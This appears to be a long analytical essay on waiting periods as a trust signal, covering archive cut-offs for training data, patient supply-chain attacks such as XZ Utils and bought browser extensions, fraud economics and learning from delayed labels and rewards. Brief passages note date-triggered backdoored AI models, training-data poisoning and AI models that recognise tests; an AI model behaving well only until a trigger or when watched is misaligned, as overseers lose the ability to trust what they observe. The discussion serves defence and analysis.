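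Dates are useful partly because they provide a check on the programs that detect machine-written text, which also flag some pages from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues assume that very little AI text existed then, so they treat most of those flags as false alarms and use them to correct the figures for later pages.

If an archive saved a page before November 30, 2022, nothing in that copy came from ChatGPT. The date doesn't prove that a person wrote it, because spammers were already using earlier language models, automatic translation and templates. It also doesn't show that the text is accurate.

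A date printed on the page is much weaker evidence than an archive's date, since the author can write any date, and an honest owner may update an old page without changing its date. A developer who relies on an archive's date must train on the archived copy, not the live page.

The right cut-off also depends on the developer's concern. Late 2022 is reasonable for avoiding machine-written text, but a cut-off for avoiding poisoned data should be earlier, before anyone had a reason to target training data. Carlini and colleagues note that English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. An attacker could have had a motive to poison Wikipedia at least four years before ChatGPT.

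### What old data leaves out

A fixed cut-off has the same drawback as the 1998 limit proposed for old court documents, because newer text never becomes eligible. By December 2026, a model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would lack four years of events, laws and discoveries. Its training data would not cover the React2Shell flaw, for example, so it might recommend affected software.

The cut-off also excludes a lot of human writing. In August 2026, about three-quarters of pages had no AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the best-connected websites contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected. A developer who needs recent text could favour the best-connected sites, but would lose many pages from small businesses, local organisations and individuals.

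A short holding period has far smaller drawbacks. If Wikimedia releases a snapshot once a month, the latest one is about two weeks old on average, so an extra day hardly matters to a developer who will spend months training a model. It matters more to a service that looks up current facts. Wikimedia Enterprise has supplied such services with hourly files since July 2025, and it marks articles about breaking news. A service could show those articles immediately with a warning and wait a day before using them for training.

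Old copies also miss later corrections. Editors continue to fix mistakes on the live page, but a dataset from 2022 keeps its errors, including claims from papers that journals have since retracted. Developers can avoid some of these errors by checking old text against newer information. For example, they could use articles saved before ChatGPT and remove passages that cite papers on a current list of retractions.

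## Attackers who wait

An attacker who knows how long a waiting rule lasts can plan around it. They can behave well until they reach the required age, buy something old enough, or hijack something old enough that belongs to someone else. These methods differ in how much money or effort they take and in how long the attacker has before anyone notices, so a rule that stops hijackers may not stop someone who has behaved well for two years.

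### Earned age: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a compression tool that many versions of Linux include. In 2021 its maintainer was Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer with little time for it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code records to reconstruct how someone using the name Jia Tan took over much of his work.

Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch, or proposed change, on October 29, 2021, and many useful ones followed. Between April and June 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. Many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented these people. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published their first release.

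Jia Tan added the backdoor on February 23, 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, and hid it in files that looked like test data. The next day's release, version 5.6.0, contained a build script that inserted it into the finished program. On several popular versions of Linux, it would have let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor by chance. According to TechTarget, Freund noticed slow logins and surprisingly high processor use. He reported the backdoor privately on March 28, when version 5.6.0 was 33 days old, so a team with a 30-day holding period could already have installed that version. The backdoor had also passed through Debian's waiting period, entering its unstable edition in late February and its testing edition on March 5.

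Some attackers wait much longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes five browser extensions that worked normally from 2018 until mid-2024, when an update made them download and run new code every hour. These five had 300,000 users. The other 4 million victims had installed five more extensions from the same publisher, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025).

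### Bought age: accounts, extensions and expired domains

Buying an old account is faster than waiting for one to age, and accounts are sold openly. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. These are advertisements, not completed sales, and many buyers may want an account's audience rather than its age. Buyers also have trouble checking what they are getting. For example, sellers described 185 of the accounts as verified YouTube accounts but provided no links to the channels.

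Extensions are more useful to an attacker because browsers update them automatically, which gives a new owner immediate access to every existing user. The Hacker News (2026) reported on QuickLens, an image-search extension with 7,000 users. Its developer offered it for sale on October 11, 2025, two days after publishing it. It changed owners on February 1, 2026, and the buyer waited 16 days, until February 17, to release a malicious update.

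Some attackers both build their own browser extensions and buy existing ones. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) describes one group's malicious extensions. According to CyberInsider, the group created 14 of the 19 itself, publishing clean versions first, and acquired the other five from legitimate developers. One of those five had about 80,000 users when it turned malicious.

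An attacker can also buy an expired domain that old software still relies on, much as one can buy the domains in an old image dataset. *A Translator Extension, a Lapsed Domain, and 87,000 Installs* (DeJong, 2026) describes a case in which someone bought the lapsed domain behind a translation extension for Microsoft's Edge browser. Eight days later, on February 27, 2026, a new version of the extension appeared. About three months after the purchase, an employee in a company's finance team compared two translators in Microsoft's official store and installed this one. It translated pages, but it also sent the address of every page the employee visited to the new owner's server and inserted code from that server into those pages.

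This went on for 99 days, until the company asked DeJong's security firm to investigate unexplained activity on the employee's credit card. Antivirus records covering more than a year showed nothing, because the extension did everything inside the browser. The computer's main security logs went back 11 days at most. The evidence was in the browser history, which listed 231 visits to advertising and affiliate sites. The store listing had a "Featured" badge, a five-star rating and about 78,000 users, later more than 87,000. The growing number of users was not good evidence of safety, because those users hadn't noticed anything either.

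Owners of trusted software can also rent out access to its users. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Browser Extension a Botnet Backdoor?* (2021) describes a company that paid extension developers to include code that routed its customers' web traffic through users' browsers. The company looked for extensions with at least 50,000 users and offered $15 to $45 a month per 1,000 active users, so an extension with 50,000 active users would earn its owner $750 to $2,250 a month.

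### Hijacked age: axios

Attackers who hijack an established package do not have to wait. The attacker behind the malicious axios releases of March 31, 2026 needed to take over only one maintainer's account to gain all of the package's reputation. Datadog notes that 174,000 other npm packages depended on axios.

A hijacked account has a rightful owner, who may notice a release they didn't make and take the account back. People discovered the bad axios versions within about three hours. In the s1ngularity attack, also on npm, the malicious packages were online for about four hours, and it took another hour to revoke the attacker's access. Hijackers therefore have to hurry, which is why even a one-day holding period works so well against stolen accounts. Jia Tan was a real maintainer, so there was no other owner to take the account back and no such pressure to hurry.

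### Code that waits after installation

An attacker can publish malicious code and leave it inactive instead of waiting to publish it. Datadog warns that attackers may do this more often as holding periods spread, and that people take longer to discover code that doesn't run on installation.

SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) reports that version 7.0.18 of ModHeader, an extension with more than 1.6 million downloads, contained code to record which domains a user visited and send them to a server each day. The feature was off by default, but its encryption key and upload schedule were already in place. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* analyses another extension, which had permission to work on every website but no code that used it. A later update could have added that code without changing the file that declares the extension's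 permissions.

Developers can train an AI model to behave well until a given date, so its good behaviour before that date is not evidence of how it will behave afterward.

### How common deliberately aged domains are

Liu, Li and Xu (2021), in *Strategically Aged Domain Detection*, tried to find domains that attackers had registered well before using them. Their employer, Palo Alto Networks, sees how often its customers' computers look up each domain. They searched for domains that had long been among the 75% looked up least and then quickly rose into the top 5%, because a legitimate new service usually grows gradually.

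In 2018, the spies who hid malware in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software registered a domain for the attack. After two quiet years, its traffic rose about 165-fold. Two domains used by the Pegasus phone spyware were registered in 2019 and became active in July 2021.

In September 2021 the method picked out about 26,000 old domains a day whose traffic had suddenly surged. Of these, 3.8% were malicious, compared with 1.27% of newly registered domains, so a surge is a better warning sign than newness. The comparison doesn't show that old domains in general are more dangerous than new ones, because it leaves out old domains without a surge. Blocking all 26,000 would stop about 25 domains not known to be malicious for each malicious one, so a surge is better used to trigger an inspection than a block.

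Palo Alto Networks researchers suspected that many criminals do not age their domains. In their 2020 study of parked domains, as summarised by Cybersecurity Dive, about 60,000 became malicious, nearly a third of them within 10 days of being parked. The VirusTotal figures from 2026 are consistent with this, though they leave out the oldest domains. Rules based on age therefore still catch many careless attackers, but they probably miss the most capable ones.

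### Bust-out fraud

Lenders face patient attackers too. In bust-out fraud, someone opens credit accounts, often under a stolen identity, makes regular payments for a while, then borrows up to the limit and disappears. The fraudster can build a good repayment record by repaying small amounts. Such a record is normally excellent evidence because it consists of real outcomes, but it covers only the loans already repaid.

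The size of the problem is hard to measure because lenders usually record losses from bust-out fraud as ordinary defaults. A borrower who planned to disappear can leave the same records as one who lost a job. FICO's *Is Bust-Out Fraud Hiding as Bad Debt on Your Balance Sheet?* cites analysts' estimates that bust-out fraud accounts for 10% to 15% of banks' unsecured bad debt. Gonzalez writes in *Bust-out fraud is accelerating, costing auto lenders millions* that the loss may become visible only after it is on the lender's books. Gonzalez's company, Informed.IQ, attributes $11.8 million in car-loan losses over 180 days to a small set of identified cases, and estimates that such fraud is growing by 10% to 15% a year.

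In a 2026 survey of 115 American financial institutions, 56% said bust-out fraud was among their fastest-growing fraud problems, according to The Credit Union Connection. Zest AI, which sells lending software, commissioned the survey, and FICO and Informed.IQ also sell products to lenders. The growth is believable, but there is little reason to trust the exact figures until lenders publish how they distinguish bust-outs from other defaults.

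### The attacker's calculation

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what the attacker spends while waiting and what they can take at the end. Suppose an attacker spends *a* each month to keep an account in good standing, and can take *V* after *T* months. Let *r* be a monthly factor that combines the account's chance of surviving the month with the attacker's impatience. If *r* is 0.9, each month of delay reduces the value of the eventual payoff by a tenth.

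The attacker pays the upkeep at the start of each month, as long as the account survives. The expected cost, valued at the start, is a·(1 + r + r² + … + r^(T−1)), which equals a·(1 − r^T)/(1 − r). The payoff is worth V·r^T at the start. Waiting is therefore unprofitable when

V·r^T < a·(1 − r^T)/(1 − r)

With a = 1, r = 0.9 and T = 12, the upkeep is worth about 7.2 and the payoff is worth only 28% of V, so the attacker is deterred only if V is below about 25. The table gives this limit for other cases, in months of upkeep.

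| Length of wait | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| 12 months | 68 | 25 | 14 |
| 24 months | 1,054 | 115 | 31 |
| 36 months | 15,402 | 434 | 53 |

Long waits strongly deter attackers who are impatient or likely to lose the account. They do much less against the patient attackers in the last column, for whom tripling the wait from one year to three raises the limit only from 14 to 53.

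Suppose keeping a shopping account in good standing costs $20 a month, and a fraudster could use it to steal $10,000. To deter a fraudster with r = 0.98, the shop would have to impose a wait of almost ten years. Alternatively, it could cap what a year-old account can take at about $270. Few honest customers would wait ten years, but most could accept the cap, since it affects them only when they want to buy something that costs more. This is why capping what a newly trusted party can take usually matters more than lengthening the wait.

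The XZ Utils backdoor shows that a wait is a weak deterrent on its own. If r was 0.98, 28 months of work deterred only attackers who expected a payoff below about 38 months of upkeep. Even if Jia Tan's work cost $10,000 a month, the backdoor had to be worth only about $380,000. Secret access to servers around the world would be worth far more to a government or a large criminal group.

The inequality has two important gaps. First, an attacker can buy an old account. The buyer pays a price instead of the upkeep and may wait only two weeks, so the original wait matters only through its effect on the price. Second, good behaviour can be profitable. If an account earns its owner money every month, its upkeep is negative, and no wait will deter an attack.

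In that situation the owner compares the gain from attacking with the income from staying honest. An income of b a month, starting now, is worth b/(1 − r), or 10 months' income when r is 0.9 and 50 months' when it is 0.98. A patient owner therefore has more to lose by attacking, which helps the defender. But many extension developers earn almost nothing from their work, so even an offer of $750 a month may be hard to refuse.

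### Reputation and cheap names

The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an adviser who reports repeatedly to someone who can't tell whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy builds credibility by telling the truth while little is at stake, then lies once the stakes are high enough to justify losing that credibility. Until then, the enemy's reports are useful, as Jia Tan's early patches were.

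The number of honest actions therefore matters less than how tempting it was to cheat. Someone who has repaid ten $100 loans has shown very little about whether they would repay a $20,000 loan.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why communities distrust newcomers. If names are free and everyone trusts newcomers, a cheat can return under a new name after each theft. Established members therefore have to make newcomers earn their trust, even though most newcomers are honest. Friedman and Resnick showed that communities can't do much better than this while names remain free. They considered charging for names, which would exclude some poorer people, and giving each person one free name that they could never replace.

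People have a strong reason to protect a name they can't replace, but only if they can't sell it. The trade in accounts and extensions undermines both probation for newcomers and limiting each person to one name, because a buyer who has earned no trust can use a name that is already trusted.

### Resetting the clock

An obvious defense against attackers who buy an aged extension is to reset its age to zero after the sale. LayerX, a browser-security company, found several cases in which malicious functions appeared immediately after an extension changed owner. A 30-day hold on updates after a sale would have delayed QuickLens' malicious update, which came 16 days after the sale. It would also have delayed the translator's new version if the store had treated the domain purchase as a change of owner.

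Attackers would adapt by waiting 31 days, and would have little trouble doing so. A reset would mainly give inspectors time and warn users. Make Tech Easier points out that users currently get no notice when an extension's owner changes. A notice would be easy to provide and would burden honest buyers less than a month's hold on updates.

A reset also requires somebody to know about the sale. If the seller just hands over the password, the store's records may not change. A reset after a sale would not have helped with XZ Utils, where nobody sold anything. Even if Linux distributors had restarted the clock when Jia Tan published a first release, 11 months would have passed before the backdoor appeared.

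Changes in behaviour are harder to hide than changes of owner. Such changes include the traffic surges described by Liu and colleagues and releases with a weaker signed record than an earlier one, which pnpm has a rule against. LayerX's cases suggest that contact with a new domain is another, because the attackers registered the domains that controlled the extensions shortly before publishing the malicious updates. A long-trusted extension that suddenly contacts a week-old domain deserves an inspection.

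### Unannounced checks and code inspection

A check at a known time tests only how the attacker behaves at that time. Suppose an extension store instead tested each extension at random moments, once every 30 days on average. The chance of at least one test during the translator's 99 days on the employee's computer would have been about 96%. If each test had only a 50% chance of recognising the malicious code, the store would still have had about an 81% chance of catching it.

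These tests have to continue after the store grants trust. There may be nothing to find before an attack, so adding checks then would not lower r or make waiting less attractive. Testers must also look like ordinary users. Liu and colleagues found a phishing page that sent visitors to a fake site if the web address contained a particular code and to the real bank otherwise. AI models that identify a situation as a probable test pose a similar problem.

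Inspecting code during a holding period works best when the harmful code is already present, as with ModHeader's inactive data collection. QuickLens's harmful code arrived later from a server and never appeared in the extension's files, so inspectors would have found only a function that created an image element. They could still have noticed that the extension removed websites' security protections and contacted an outside server every five minutes. Checking what a program can do is therefore more useful than searching only for known malicious code.

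The XZ Utils backdoor was even harder to detect. The release contained a build script that was missing from the public source code, but legitimate releases routinely add such scripts too. When a testing tool reported errors in the backdoor's code on March 4, Jia Tan published a false explanation and then a corrected backdoor.

### Limits on what trust can buy

A cap on a new account has to rise eventually, but how fast it rises affects how much a fraudster gains by waiting. If a lender multiplies a borrower's limit by g each month, the value to a fraudster of waiting T months is proportional to (g·r)^T, before subtracting upkeep. When g·r is greater than 1, each extra month of good behaviour makes the theft more valuable. This happens if the limit doubles more often than about every 6.6 months for r = 0.9, or every 34 months for r = 0.98. Automatic increases for good behaviour can therefore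 reward fraudsters for waiting.

The cap must also cover everything the attacker can take. Gonzalez describes how bust-out rings borrow from several lenders in rapid succession. Five lenders that each set a careful limit of $5,000 could together lose $25,000, unless they learn of one another's loans in time to refuse new ones.

The software equivalent of a spending limit is a restriction on what each component can reach. The XZ backdoor worked only because some versions of Linux had modified their remote-login program to also load XZ's compression code. Arch Linux and Gentoo had not made that change, so the backdoor could not reach their login programs. On February 29, 2024, five days after the malicious release, a developer proposed removing the connection in other versions too, for unrelated reasons, which would apparently have undone more than two years of the attacker's work.

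## Learning from outcomes that arrive late

A cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment until a statement arrives weeks later. Meanwhile, the bank has to judge millions of new payments. It can hold a few suspicious ones for investigation, but it approves most payments based on a classifier's score. The latest payments best reflect what criminals are doing now, but they have the fewest known outcomes for the classifier to learn from.

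### Purchases that nobody has disputed yet

Suppose cardholders have disputed 0.2% of the purchases they made a month ago. In the bank's older records, only 40% of disputes arrived within 30 days, so the eventual total should be about 0.2% / 0.4 = 0.5%. If the bank labels every undisputed purchase as honest at this point, it mislabels about three of every five bad purchases.

A month without a dispute is weak evidence that a single purchase was honest. Of every 1,000 purchases, two are disputed within the first month and three are disputed later. A purchase that is still undisputed after a month therefore has a 0.3% chance of being disputed, down from 0.5% at the start.

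The correction works only if the pattern of delays stays the same. If criminals switch to small charges that customers overlook, perhaps only 20% of disputes will arrive within a month, and the same 0.2% will mean a true rate of 1%. The bank can't detect the change until the late disputes come in. Even the final count omits fraud that nobody notices and includes some legitimate purchases that customers dispute by mistake.

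Real delays can be much shorter than in this example. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that banks had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but a large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90% of these cards had at least one more transaction within a day. A bank can use those later transactions to reassess earlier ones before anyone complains, since a strange purchase on Tuesday makes Monday's purchase more suspicious.

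### Training on late fraud labels

Banks can label some card payments early because investigators phone the owners of the most suspicious cards and usually learn at once whether the payments were fraudulent. Every other payment gets its label later, when the customer disputes it or when enough time passes that the bank assumes it was genuine. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested how best to combine the early and late labels, using more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent.

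The experiment replayed the payments day by day. Each day the classifier picked the riskiest payments, simulated investigators checked 100 cards, and all other labels arrived a week late. The table shows what share of the classifier's picks were fraudulent for each set of training data.

| Training data | 2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 50% | 57% |
| Late labels and investigators' findings, pooled | 54% | 61% |
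| All labels from the past week, as if known immediately | 58% | 63% |
| Investigators' findings only | 73% | 73% |
| Two separate classifiers, with their scores averaged | 75% | 77% |

The first and third rows differ by six to eight percentage points, which is the effect of the delay. More surprisingly, the investigators' findings were more useful than a complete set of fresh labels, despite being far fewer. They cover the suspicious payments, which a classifier has to tell apart when it can raise only 100 alerts. A classifier trained only on these findings was the worst of the five at ranking ordinary payments, which is why it helped to average its scores with those of a classifier trained on late labels.

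Separate training matters because late labels vastly outnumber the investigators' findings, which would have little influence on a classifier trained on both. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried a standard correction for unrepresentative samples, which gives more weight to examples that resemble the whole population. The correction lowered the precision of the classifier trained on investigators' findings from 73% to 68% on the later data, because it reduced the influence of the most suspicious payments.

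When labels arrived 15 days late, retraining on them barely helped a classifier keep up with change. In 2014–2015, a classifier retrained daily on these labels found 24 defrauded cards per 100 checked, and one that was never retrained found 23. The combined method found 38. These figures are lower than those in the table because several fraudulent payments can come from one card. None of the figures account for unreported fraud, which was treated as genuine in both training and scoring.

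### Clicks that may still become sales

Advertisers have a similar problem but more data. They want to know how likely a click on an ad is to produce a sale, because that determines what the ad is worth. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) points out that a click is visible within seconds, but any sale comes hours or days later.

The delay varies a lot between advertisers. In one dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of sales came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). *MTL-MHOL* (2026) found that 45.6% of sales in a 12-day Criteo dataset came within a day of the first view of the ad, but that every recorded sale for two private advertisers took less than 23 hours.

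Counting every click that hasn't yet led to a sale as a lost sale makes an advertiser's new campaigns look worse than they are. Waiting 30 days for the true labels avoids that error but leaves the model without training data from the past month.

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed a way to learn from recent clicks without pretending to know their outcomes. The method estimates two things for each click, the chance p that it will ever lead to a sale and the rate λ at which sales arrive if they are coming. If the delay follows an exponential distribution, a click that has been silent for e days still has this chance of leading to a sale:

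p·exp(−λe) / (1 − p + p·exp(−λe))

This is the same updating formula as for unflagged packages, with sales in place of faults. Suppose p is 10% and sales take five days on average, so λ is 0.2. After one day without a sale, the chance that one will still come is 8.3%, so the wait has provided little evidence. After ten days it is 1.5%, and treating the click as a lost sale is nearly right.

A click that leads to a sale after d days contributes p·λ·exp(−λd) to the likelihood of the data, and a click with no sale after e days contributes 1 − p + p·exp(−λe). Training adjusts the estimates of p and λ to maximize this likelihood. Predictions of new sales use only p.

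Yasui and Kato (2020), in *Learning Classifiers under Delayed Feedback with a Time Window Assumption*, compared Chapelle's model with several alternatives on Criteo's records. For each of seven test days, they trained the models on the previous three weeks of data, slightly under 6 million clicks. The table gives the log loss, a measure of error that gives heavy weight to confident mistakes. Lower is better. The averages for the first four and last two days come from their daily results.

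| Treatment of recent clicks | First four days | Last two days | All seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count silence as no sale | 0.350 | 0.311 | 0.371 |
| Leave out clicks until a fixed window has passed | 0.321 | 0.495 | 0.408 |
| Chapelle's model | 0.350 | 0.286 | 0.365 |
| Reweight recent clicks | 0.322 | 0.175 | 0.312 |
| Correct for late sales using older clicks | 0.286 | 0.327 | 0.347 |

On the first four days, the method that waited out the window did better than the one that ignored the delay. On the last two it did much worse, because new campaigns with higher sales rates had started and were not yet in its training data. A holding period for training data therefore assumes that conditions won't change much before the period ends.

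Reweighting did best overall. If half of all eventual sales arrive within two days, this method counts each sale from a two-day-old click twice, to stand in for one that hasn't arrived, and counts clicks with no sale yet slightly less than once. But the size of its advantage is doubtful. On the last day it predicted 99.5% of outcomes correctly, which is hard to believe for predictions of who will buy. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020), which introduced the method, reported a log loss only 1.5% below that of Chapelle's model, compared with about 15% here.

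Even a sale may not be final, because the customer can return the goods. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with two delays, one until the purchase and another until a refund. A label can change from no to yes after the purchase and back to no after the refund.

Silence can also be a bad sign. Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims, ten of them fraudulent, and quickly clears 80 of the honest ones. Half of the 20 unresolved claims are then fraudulent. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) measures how much information about all the labels a learner gets from those that arrive before a deadline and from the silence of the rest. When the two outcomes are equally common, the learner's share of the information is at most about 2.4 times the share of labels received, so a learner with 20% of the labels has at most 49% of the information.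 When one outcome is much rarer, silence can reveal far more than this, or it can leave the learner less certain than before, as with the insurer's unresolved claims.

### Rewards at the end of a sequence

In fraud detection and advertising, the learner knows which payment or click a late result belongs to. In reinforcement learning, a single result may follow a long series of actions, and the learner has to work out which of them contributed to it.

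A learner's reward is the score it receives. Most methods discount late rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for 37% of its value. With γ = 0.9, it counts for 0.003%, so the learner practically ignores it. Discounting determines how much a late reward is worth, but it doesn't identify the action that earned it. Researchers call the problem of identifying that action the credit assignment problem.

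Suppose a simulated robot must pick up a key, cross a room and unlock a door, and gets a reward of 1 only when the door opens. A common method keeps an estimate at each step of the eventual reward. After each step, it moves that step's estimate halfway toward the next step's estimate, or toward the reward if the step was the last. All the estimates start at zero, and there is no discounting.

| Successful attempts so far | Pick up the key | Cross the room | Unlock the door |
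|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The credit moves back one step per attempt, so the robot has to succeed three times, largely by luck, before it learns anything about the key. With 100 steps, it would have to succeed 100 times.

One shortcut is to wait until the end and credit every step with the full result. The credit reaches the first step directly, but the result also depends on everything else that happened. Suppose each action gains or loses one point, the robot chooses at random, and it sees only the total. A good first action is worth two points more than a bad one. With ten actions, the other nine vary the total by about three points, and it takes about 36 attempts for the difference to reach two standard errors. With 100 actions, it takes about 396 attempts, each ten times as long. If the robot saw the points after each action,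 it would only need to try the good and bad first actions once each.

*RUDDER* (2018) was an influential attempt to get around this by moving the reward back to the actions that earned it. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), RUDDER trains a neural network to predict the final result of an attempt, then splits the prediction into contributions from individual steps. If the predicted chance of opening the door rises from 20% to 70% when the robot picks up the key, that step immediately gets a reward of 0.5. RUDDER did well compared with methods that pass credit back gradually on artificial tasks with long delays.

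Later methods simplified the idea. One assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards add up as closely as possible to the final result, without a separate predictor. Another gives every step an equal share and relies on many attempts to average out the errors. A third fits the final result using only a random selection of steps, which takes less computing. All three need varied attempts. If the robot always picks up both a hat and the key, no way of dividing up past rewards can show which of the two opened the door.

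### Language-model agents and the reward for finishing

An AI agent that repairs software may read files, edit code and run commands for a hundred steps before a set of tests shows whether the repair works. Developers often train such agents with the equal-share approach and a great many attempts. In a popular method called group relative policy optimization, the agent tries the same task several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so every step of a successful attempt gets a credit of 0.75 and every step of a failed one gets −0.25. (Many versions then rescale these numbers.)

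A successful attempt usually contains some useless steps, and they get the same credit as the good ones. A worse problem is that the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts with no successes. If the agent completes a task 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain only failures.

The method still works when the agent succeeds often enough. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) used a variant of it in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. Training raised their model's success rate on a standard set of real software problems from 20% to 39%.

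Better credit assignment can add to that. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) found points where different attempts at a task reached exactly the same situation, then compared what happened after each choice. Compared with giving every step equal credit, this raised success rates by more than 12 percentage points on simulated household tasks and more than nine on a simulated shopping site. Situations repeat much less often in a large software project than in a small simulated house, because two attempts rarely leave the code in an identical state.

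Simulations also leave out the real waiting time, which is the part of the delay that matters most to this subject. An agent can finish thousands of simulated shopping trips in an hour, so late rewards mainly increase the amount of computing its developers need. But if the reward is whether a customer is still satisfied a year later, more computing won't make it arrive sooner.

### When delay adds to the loss and when it multiplies it

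How much a delay harms learning depends on whether old results still apply when they arrive. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options and sees each result after a delay. They measured its regret, which is how much less it earned than it would have by always choosing the single best option.

Suppose a shop is choosing between two designs for a web page, and each has fixed odds of producing a sale. A result from an old visitor is as informative as one from a new visitor who saw the same design. The shop can store late results in a queue for each design and feed them to an ordinary learning method, which runs as it would without a delay. The only extra loss comes from showing the worse design to more visitors while the shop waits for results. If results arrive 99 visitors late and the designs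 differ by 0.1 sales per visitor, the extra loss is at most 9.9 sales, however many visitors come afterwards.

This argument fails if an adversary chooses the outcomes, because a result from 99 rounds ago may no longer apply. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running several copies of the ordinary method. Each copy makes a new choice only after receiving the result of its last one. With a delay of 99 rounds, this takes 100 copies, each making one choice every 100 rounds.

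If the ordinary method's regret after n rounds is √n, then its regret after 10,000 rounds without delay is 100. With the delay, each of the 100 copies plays 100 rounds and has a regret of 10, so the total is 1,000, ten times as much. If the odds were fixed, the delay would add about 10 to the original 100.

The adversary can force a loss of this kind by keeping the outcomes the same for a block of 100 rounds and then changing them, because anything the learner finds out about a block arrives when that block is over. This proof covers learners that eventually see how every option would have turned out. Joulani and colleagues expected the same pattern for learners that see only the results of their own choices, but did not prove it.

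Fraud is somewhere between the two cases. Honest customers' habits change slowly, so month-old data about them is still useful. Criminals change their methods more quickly, partly because banks have learned the old ones. This may be one reason 15-day-old labels helped so little in the tests by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, although seasonal shopping would have a similar effect.

### Replacing a late outcome with an early one

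If the true outcome takes too long to arrive, a learner can use a proxy, an early measurement that predicts it. Spotify wants to recommend shows that people will still be enjoying months later, but a show is no longer new by the time that is known. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a choice between waiting several weeks for the full result and using a quick signal that reflects it imperfectly.

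Their solution uses each part of the result as it arrives. The system first estimates how much long-term listening a show will produce, based on earlier shows, and revises the estimate as more of each listener's behaviour becomes visible. It also keeps recommending shows with uncertain estimates in order to gather more data on them. In their tests, this did substantially better than either relying on short-term signals or waiting for complete results. The longer *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that Spotify found large benefits in live experiments with users and now uses the idea in its main recommender system.

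In a simple version, suppose that 40% of people who return to a new show within a week are still listening two months later, compared with 5% of those who don't return. If 300 of a show's first 1,000 listeners return, Spotify would estimate after one week, rather than two months, that the show will keep 0.4 × 300 + 0.05 × 700 = 155 of them as long-term listeners.

*The Surrogate Index* (2019), by the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, sets out the conditions under which early measurements can replace a late outcome. The method uses older data containing both to combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. It then compares that prediction between people who did and did not receive a treatment. In a Californian job-training experiment, employment records from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment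 over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years of data.

One condition is that the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements. Suppose Spotify sends reminders that bring back another 100 listeners in the first week, but they come only because of the reminder and are no more likely to stay. The predicted number of long-term listeners rises from 155 to 190, but the true number stays at 155. Similarly, when someone rates an AI's advice before trying it, a confident tone can raise the rating without improving the result.

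The link between early and late measurements must also be the same in the new case as in the old data. If the new show is a short series that ends after three weeks, perhaps only 10% of the returning listeners will still be there after two months, which would make the true number 65, less than half the prediction. The smaller standard error does not protect against either failure, because it shows only how precisely the study has measured the prediction.

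Gaikwad cites a theorem by Esposito and colleagues that shows how much a reliable early signal can help. With K options, T rounds, a delay of d rounds and S possible values of the early signal, the regret grows roughly as

√((K + min(S, d))·T)

For two options, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 99, this is about 1,005 if the signal has 99 or more possible values and about 224 if it has three. With only three values, the learner can soon work out what each one leads to and mostly stop waiting for the outcome. But the result holds only if each signal value's odds of leading to each outcome stay fixed. If an adversary can change those odds, the signal doesn't reduce the regret at all.

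A learning system can weaken the link between the early measurement and the later outcome even without an adversary. It repeats whatever raises the early measurement, so if reminders do that more easily than good shows, it will send more reminders. If the older data contains few reminders, the prediction won't reflect that they don't improve the later outcome.

The best safeguard is to keep collecting some of the late outcomes. Spotify could follow a random 200 of the short series' listeners for two months and find that only about 13 became long-term listeners when 31 were predicted to, a difference too large to be due to chance. In those two months, a system making 10,000 recommendations a day would make about 600,000, so it makes sense to limit how many can rely on an unchecked prediction.

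## Judging an AI's advice after its consequences are known

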